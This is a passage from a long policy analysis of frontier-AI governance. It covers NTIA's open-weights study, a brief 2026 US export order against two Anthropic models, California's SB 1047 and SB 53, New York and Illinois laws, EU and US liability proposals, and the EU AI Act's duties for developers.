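They would then evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. NTIA wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If the runway were twelve months, officials who spotted a dangerous ability in a closed model would have about a year to decide whether developers could publish open models with the same ability. NTIA warned against using any single number to identify dangerous models. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly by size, as having at least tens of billions of parameters.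 But Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat its older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

Finally, officials would act if the extra risks substantially outweighed the extra benefits. Some responses would not restrict the weights, such as controlling dangerous physical materials or improving filters against fraudulent email. Stronger responses would let the public use a model only on a company's servers, require a licence before release, or ban distribution. NTIA thought these restrictions would heavily burden open development and should require significant evidence of risk. It mentioned that existing export law might provide the authority for them, but did not examine this in detail.

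Five months earlier, Gladstone's action plan had urged authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful model weights, possibly with prison terms. NTIA accepted one of the plan's main premises, that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open model, so restrictions work best before then. They disagreed about the burden of proof. Gladstone thought an irreversible danger justified acting early, while NTIA wanted evidence of risk before the government restricted something useful.

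NTIA had the better argument in 2024, when open models trailed the best closed ones and even Edouard Harris thought nobody could yet measure their danger. But its approach works only if officials notice a danger and respond in time, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks. CAISI's evaluations have since filled part of that gap. Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that in June 2026 there was still no published standard tying particular findings to particular restrictions.

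NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and the government did not restrict them, so this counts as a match. It is weak evidence that the government acted on the study, because a government that ignored the study would also have left open weights unrestricted.

### A control on closed weights that never took effect

In the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that covered the weights of certain advanced closed models as well as chips. Developers would generally have needed a licence to send a copy of the weights abroad if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rules. Foreign customers could still have used the model over the internet, because the control applied only to the weights.

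The rule exempted open weights because BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it.

Oddly, the exemption meant that a company might have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. In practice, companies had strong commercial reasons not to give away their best models. The exemption would have looked much worse if an open model had matched the best closed models.

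NTIA belongs to the same department and had reached a similar conclusion about open weights six months earlier. Its study may well have influenced the exemption, but agreement between the two offices does not prove that it did.

When the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, BIS told its officers not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations, however, and BIS did not formally remove the category for model weights until 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The category therefore still existed in June 2026, but the Commerce Department relied on other powers.

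### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, as the first Mythos model had in April.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

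The department acted after another company reported that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow and said that it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

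Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because no developer can currently make safeguards impossible to defeat. It later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models had reproduced the results in question. Outsiders had little to compare those tests with because, according to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

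Whether the order was justified also depends on which test a government should apply. Hoefer distinguishes two. Under the narrower test, which is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk, a government restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something new. Under the broader test, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is already available. Hoefer notes that the broader test is easier to apply and lets officials act before a danger spreads, but could cover nearly every frontier model. The order would fail NTIA's test if Anthropic described the facts correctly, but might pass if Sacks did.

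Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees or its own. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials could check a short list of organisations much more easily than the general public.

On the same day, OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process" for later releases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Sam Altman acknowledged that extensive safety testing was needed but disliked the idea of the government picking the customers.

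Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In his letter, he wrote that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and computing power for joint research.

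The settlement's promise about future models probably matters most. The order covered only two models, but the promise gave officials a role in discussions about releases that no order covered.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment period that normally precedes a rule. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.

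He claimed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown thought the models' reported cyber abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that concern is a poor fit for a worldwide order, which applied to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer. Lutnick also did not explain which military uses concerned him.

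It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. When people use Fable 5, they send a question over the internet and receive an answer, while the weights stay on a server. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, export law counts this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that applying this "deemed export" rule to people who only use a model is a considerable stretch, because they never see its weights, design or code.

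BIS had taken a different view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of software was not an export if the company transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Much of the bill, which was still pending in June, would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

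The department could reply that access to a model gives away some of what its weights contain. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule excludes that version anyway.

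Another theory, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. They might contain information necessary to develop or use equipment and software for cyberattacks, which the regulations already cover. This seems reasonable for a particular dangerous answer. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole, so it also stopped foreigners from using them for harmless tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

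The weights would have been the safest legal target, because they are plainly an item a company can send abroad. But ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would not have taken Fable 5 away from the public. Rozenshtein notes that such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some researchers who might have fixed the problem.

Sanctions law might not have given the government a firmer basis. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

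No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because the order had cut off its programmers in Canada, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the order was unlawful and asked the court to set it aside. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government lifted the order.

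Courts ruled on a separate dispute over the Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic's products from its supply chain. A federal judge sided with the company in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The dispute made some people suspect that the export order was punishment, but neither case was about the order.

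### Whether this amounts to licensing

Lutnick's letter did require a licence, but it was an export licence for two products already on the market. This requirement differs in several ways from the licensing laws that senators proposed.

| Feature | Romney group's proposal, April 2024 | Export order, June 2026 | Voluntary review since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new statute | Existing export law | The executive order of 2 June |
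| Who needs permission | Developers of certain models above 10²⁶ operations | Anthropic, for two models | Formally nobody |
| When the government acts | Before release | Three days after release | Before release |
| Standard | Sufficient safeguards against four threats | None stated | Secret |
| Duration | Permanent | 18 days | No end date announced |

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps from the order against Anthropic to the approval of GPT-5.6 together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main complaint is that officials can use this power in secret and without rules. It says they could, for example, let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay a company's model while approving a competitor's, but it does not claim that either has happened.

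Some later reports support its view. The Trump administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, two people familiar with the matter said, according to a July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

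In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report that the Greek news site Enikos relayed in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Even if officials present it as a request, a policy for every new model is much closer to a general rule than a letter about two models.

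*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished framework left unclear. But CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that Altman called the experience "productive".

Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on advanced AI, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato objected that no specific statute or set of rules limits when officials can do this. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, another think tank, criticised the June order for contradicting the administration's own AI Action Plan, which promised to free companies from red tape.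 Free-market groups therefore object to this kind of control, as do Trump's opponents on the left.

There are good reasons not to call it licensing. Congress has passed no statute that requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and Trump disclaimed any such requirement in his executive order of 2 June. A developer can also legally refuse a request for early access. Officials have published no general rule about when a developer must apply. Only one export order against a model was publicly known by early December 2026, and it lasted 18 days.

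For those 18 days, the order had much the same effect as a refused licence. Since then, "licensing" has been too strong a word, because a licensing law would bind every developer it covered and give each applicant a decision. The present arrangement depends on companies believing that they could receive another letter if they refuse to take part. They may face delays without the written criteria, deadline and right of appeal that a well-designed licence would provide. The arrangement also protects the public less reliably than such a licence, since a developer that declines to take part can still release its model unless officials find a legal way to stop it.

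Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The 2026 bills on blocking releases contain some of these protections.

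In November the Commerce Department published a rule on another kind of remote access, Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to such companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public has 60 days to comment. Because the rule requires a licence to export the chips, BIS did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is itself an export.

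This rule also deleted the unused category for closed weights. BIS did not replace it with a control on open weights, so American developers can still publish them without an export licence.

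## Liability: California's vetoed bill and the lighter laws that followed

A developer that publishes a model's weights may be sued if the model causes harm. A liability law can raise the developer's legal risk without requiring an official to approve each model. California's legislature passed such a bill for frontier models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

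### How liability changes a developer's incentives

Suppose a $5 million safeguard reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer that never pays for accidents bears the whole cost of the safeguard and gets little of the benefit. If the developer has to compensate everyone its model harms, skipping the safeguard costs it $10 million on average, so buying it is cheaper.

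This only works if the developer can pay. A start-up with $200 million cannot lose more than that, so the same safeguard saves it only $2 million on average, and it has a financial reason to take the risk. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm, especially if a criminal used several tools. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damages but would not make the cause easier to prove.

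Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court applying that rule might ask whether a sensible company would have bought the $5 million safeguard.

Unlike a licensing agency, courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, and until then developers choose their own precautions. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) argued that AI companies know better than most which practices prevent catastrophes, so the law should reward good results instead of prescribing rules. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it is reasonable because officials have no agreed safety test to impose.

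Liability is a weaker safeguard against the worst disasters. Like fines, damages cannot undo a biological attack, and a company that a smaller disaster would already bankrupt has little more to fear from a larger one.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047. The final version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), combined a duty of care with rules on how to meet it.

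The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The cost thresholds would have risen only with inflation. They would have protected small companies as computing became cheaper, but also exempted any dangerous model that was cheap to train.

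The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity were covered too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which resembles NTIA's idea of marginal risk.

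The vetoed bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan before training a model, describing its tests and safeguards in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full text on request. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests.

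The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was the closest it came to licensing, but the developer would have made the first judgment about the risk and would not have needed approval.

The final bill would have required developers to be able to stop training and shut down every copy of a model under their control. This excluded copies that other people had downloaded, which open developers could not have shut down. But open developers would still have had to consider how others might modify their models, which could have made publishing the weights legally risky.

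From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying with the law. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, but would not have had to adopt the recommendations.

**Customer checks.** The bill would also have applied to owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the owner would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for. The owner would also have had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down its work.

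California's vetoed bill would have let the attorney general sue developers. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million or $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which would have been a much stronger deterrent because a disaster might cost $500 million. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply.

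A court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. Companies could have written their own plans, but a weak plan would have counted against them. This was the bill's best idea, because it would have given companies a reason to improve their plans as the science of testing advanced. But companies might have settled on similar, undemanding plans and defended them as normal practice.

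### Amendments and opposition

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state much more control. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the original as a system for certifying that models complied with safety rules. Wiener narrowed the bill to very large models in June 2024, clarified who was liable for modified models, and responded to open-source developers' objections to the shutdown rule.

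Anthropic then asked for larger changes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted to remove penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk, along with the planned Frontier Model Division, the customer checks and the references to perjury. On 15 August Wiener kept the customer checks but dropped the new division and, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, the penalty for perjury. He also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, which the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as the most common standard in existing liability law.

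Anthropic wrote that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own suggestions. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the drawbacks but was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could act before any harm occurred and that the state could set binding requirements for auditors. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed the company among the bill's supporters, which makes its position sound firmer than it was.

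The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. So did two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 29 August by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

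OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Google expressed concerns in a letter to Wiener. Meta said the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, according to *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it preferred federal rules. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). More than two years later, Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier models, which weakens the case for having waited. Companies were reasonably concerned about having to follow different rules in each state.

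Some opponents were unlikely to accept any version of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a joint appeal from business groups, told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and thought they would duplicate federal work.

Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved it but objected to its underlying design. Newsom therefore faced opposition to the bill from politicians in his own party as well as from large employers in his state.

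### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He said it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model made critical decisions, used sensitive data or was deployed in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model.

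A later statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that, according to Governor Newsom's veto message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both objections can be true, because a poorly chosen threshold can miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. But they imply different remedies, and Newsom did not propose a better threshold.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give an example that supports his first objection. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in the month of the veto, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. It relied partly on extra computation while answering questions, which a threshold based on training does not count.

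Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that training computation is hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a law would have to specify whether that work counts. They would regulate companies based on size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research, instead of regulating particular models.

Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone. He wanted any law to be based on evidence of how AI's capabilities and risks were developing. Wiener answered that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that the governor's office could have raised its concerns while there was still time to amend it.

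### The commissioned report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to help him find an alternative: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that they would develop "workable guardrails" from an analysis of frontier models and their risks. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) described the project as the scholars' own work and planned to give a final report to the governor and the legislature.

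The *California Report*, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released on 17 June 2025, argued for more transparency, testing by independent evaluators and protection for employees who report dangers or violations. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July, he added requirements to publish safety information.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess their models' risks, and report serious incidents.

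| Feature | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million in computing, and some fine-tuned versions | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
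| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it uses outside evaluators |
| Computing clusters | Owners check customers who use enough power to train a covered model | No duties |
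| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 dropped most of what made the vetoed bill a liability law. It doesn't create a duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking the disclosure rules but cannot use the law to claim damages for a catastrophe. The law may still help victims indirectly, because if a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, someone suing under ordinary negligence law can use the plan as evidence.

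The new law also left most of Newsom's 2024 objections unresolved. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies whether or not a model is used in a high-risk setting. Its revenue condition focuses the main duties on large companies, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but exempts small developers from those duties even if their models are dangerous. The threshold therefore probably mattered less to Newsom than how demanding the attached duties were.

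There is good evidence that the study influenced the law. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced that SB 53 "builds on recommendations" from the study, and the July amendments followed within weeks of its publication. However, the governor had an interest in presenting the law as the product of expert advice. Legislators might also have written similar rules without the study, because SB 1047 had already contained safety plans and whistleblower protections.

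Legislators followed only some of the study's advice. The study helped to shape SB 53 as a transparency law, but it also favoured outside evaluations, a more burdensome measure. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required these evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. Earlier versions would have required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and banned the release of models that created too great a risk. According to CSIS, the audit requirement met "fierce opposition", and the final law contains none of these measures. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and uses the same computing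 and revenue conditions as SB 53.

CSIS compared six state bills and concluded that the most demanding had failed, while the more modest ones, which resembled what companies already did, had become law. The provisions that legislators cut from RAISE and SB 53 support this. But when CSIS finished the comparison in mid-2026, only SB 1047 had been rejected outright, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. The finding therefore depends on one veto and those cuts.

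Illinois is the main exception. Its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires frontier developers to use outside evaluators, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had recently abandoned. The evaluators must report violations and may face penalties if they fail to do their job. CSIS warns that this could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations, since many of them work in small organisations.

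SB 315 otherwise fits the pattern, since it has no shutdown rule and places no duties on the owners of computing clusters. Illinois shows that a state can pass a compulsory audit as part of an otherwise moderate law, so CSIS's conclusion works better as a description of whole bills than as a prediction about any single measure.

Audits may also have become more acceptable to companies. After Illinois acted, the six companies in the White House accord promised to hire external auditors. Their promise makes it harder to argue that a legal duty to do so would be unworkable, but because it is voluntary, it doesn't prove that they would support one.

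Compulsory audits need competent auditors whom the audited company cannot easily influence. Two California bills dealt with this problem. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, who would then have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

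SB 1047 used the threat of liability, whereas SB 813, as originally designed, offered companies protection from liability if they accepted outside checks. This could persuade companies to join without a legal order. But if the certifier's standards were weak, the public would lose a legal remedy and get little safety in return. Certifiers that competed for developers' fees would also have a reason to keep their standards low.

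CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted versions of independent verification, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress would use similar verification organisations. Lawmakers have therefore continued to pursue the idea even though compulsory audits were removed from SB 53 and RAISE.

### European liability law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. Under most European negligence law, a claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault and that this caused the harm. This can be very difficult if only the company knows how its system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful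 output, unless the company showed otherwise.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. The proposal failed to win enough support even though it would have made only a fairly limited change to the burden of proof and would not have made developers pay for every accident.

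The European Union had already adopted a broader reform in October 2024, a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

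The European Union's product liability law imposes strict liability and applies to AI, so governments did adopt some new liability. It was probably easier to pass because it updated 1985 rules on defective products, which covered everything from medicines to machinery, instead of creating a separate system for frontier models.

The directive is less useful against the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A power company could not use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack on its equipment, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Victims might also have trouble showing that a model was defective if a criminal deliberately misused it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that includes it in a commercial product can still be liable.

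### Federal proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed both increasing developers' liability and reducing it. In June 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make clear that generative AI companies cannot use Section 230, the law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, as a defence. The bill would have removed that possible defence without specifying how careful developers have to be.

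Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, went further in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let victims and state attorneys general sue developers over unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. The bill could cover a chatbot that injures a single child because, unlike SB 1047, it is not limited to frontier models or catastrophic harm. This broader scope makes the bill easier for the public to understand but would expose many more companies to lawsuits.

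Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed the opposite approach in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish technical information about their models. The professional would remain responsible for using the system competently. This arrangement is reasonable when a doctor can recognise a bad answer, but less so when only the developer could have found the fault.

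Congress appears to have enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. Americans who want compensation for harm from an AI model therefore still depend mainly on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products.

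## Binding rules that did pass: the European Union, South Korea and China

The European Union dropped its AI liability proposal in 2025, but it had already passed a law that puts safety duties directly on developers of frontier models. South Korea passed a narrower law, and since August 2023 China has made companies submit public chatbots to officials before launch. Governments have therefore adopted some binding measures as well as voluntary ones, but none of these laws requires a developer to prove before release that a model cannot cause a catastrophe.

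### Europe's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties are mostly about transparency, and the act exempts free and open-source models from some of them.

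The stricter level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

A model belongs to this level if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The American laws and bills mostly use a figure ten times higher. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would pass the European threshold in about three days and reach the American one in about a month.

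Companies can contest the presumption by showing that their model does not pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, and must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware require it. The power to add models addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, because officials can regulate a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

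Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The reason, according to *Recital 112* (part of the act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that companies plan large training runs and reserve the computing power well in advance. A developer may therefore have to give notice before training ends.

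Article 55 of the act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including by attacking it to find flaws, and to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

### The code of practice

These duties are too general for an engineer to follow, so the Commission had independent experts, including Bengio, write a more detailed code of practice. The Commission endorsed the code in August 2025, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. A company can refuse to sign, but must then show its compliance in another way.

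Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Under the safety chapter, a company sets out in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests its model, sends the AI Office a report, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul in 2024. The main difference is that a company now has to defend its judgement to the AI Office, which can fine it.

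The text of the act does not require outside experts to test very capable models, as CSIS points out. That requirement comes from the code, which allows exceptions, so it is harder to enforce against Meta, which did not sign it, than against a company that did. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that the act itself obliges developers to have these tests done.

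### Why the European system is not a licence

A developer gives the AI Office a notice and a safety report about its model, but can release the model in Europe without waiting for anyone to approve it.

The office's main powers apply once a model is on the market. It can demand documents, obtain access to the model and evaluate it. If that evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one may be fined.

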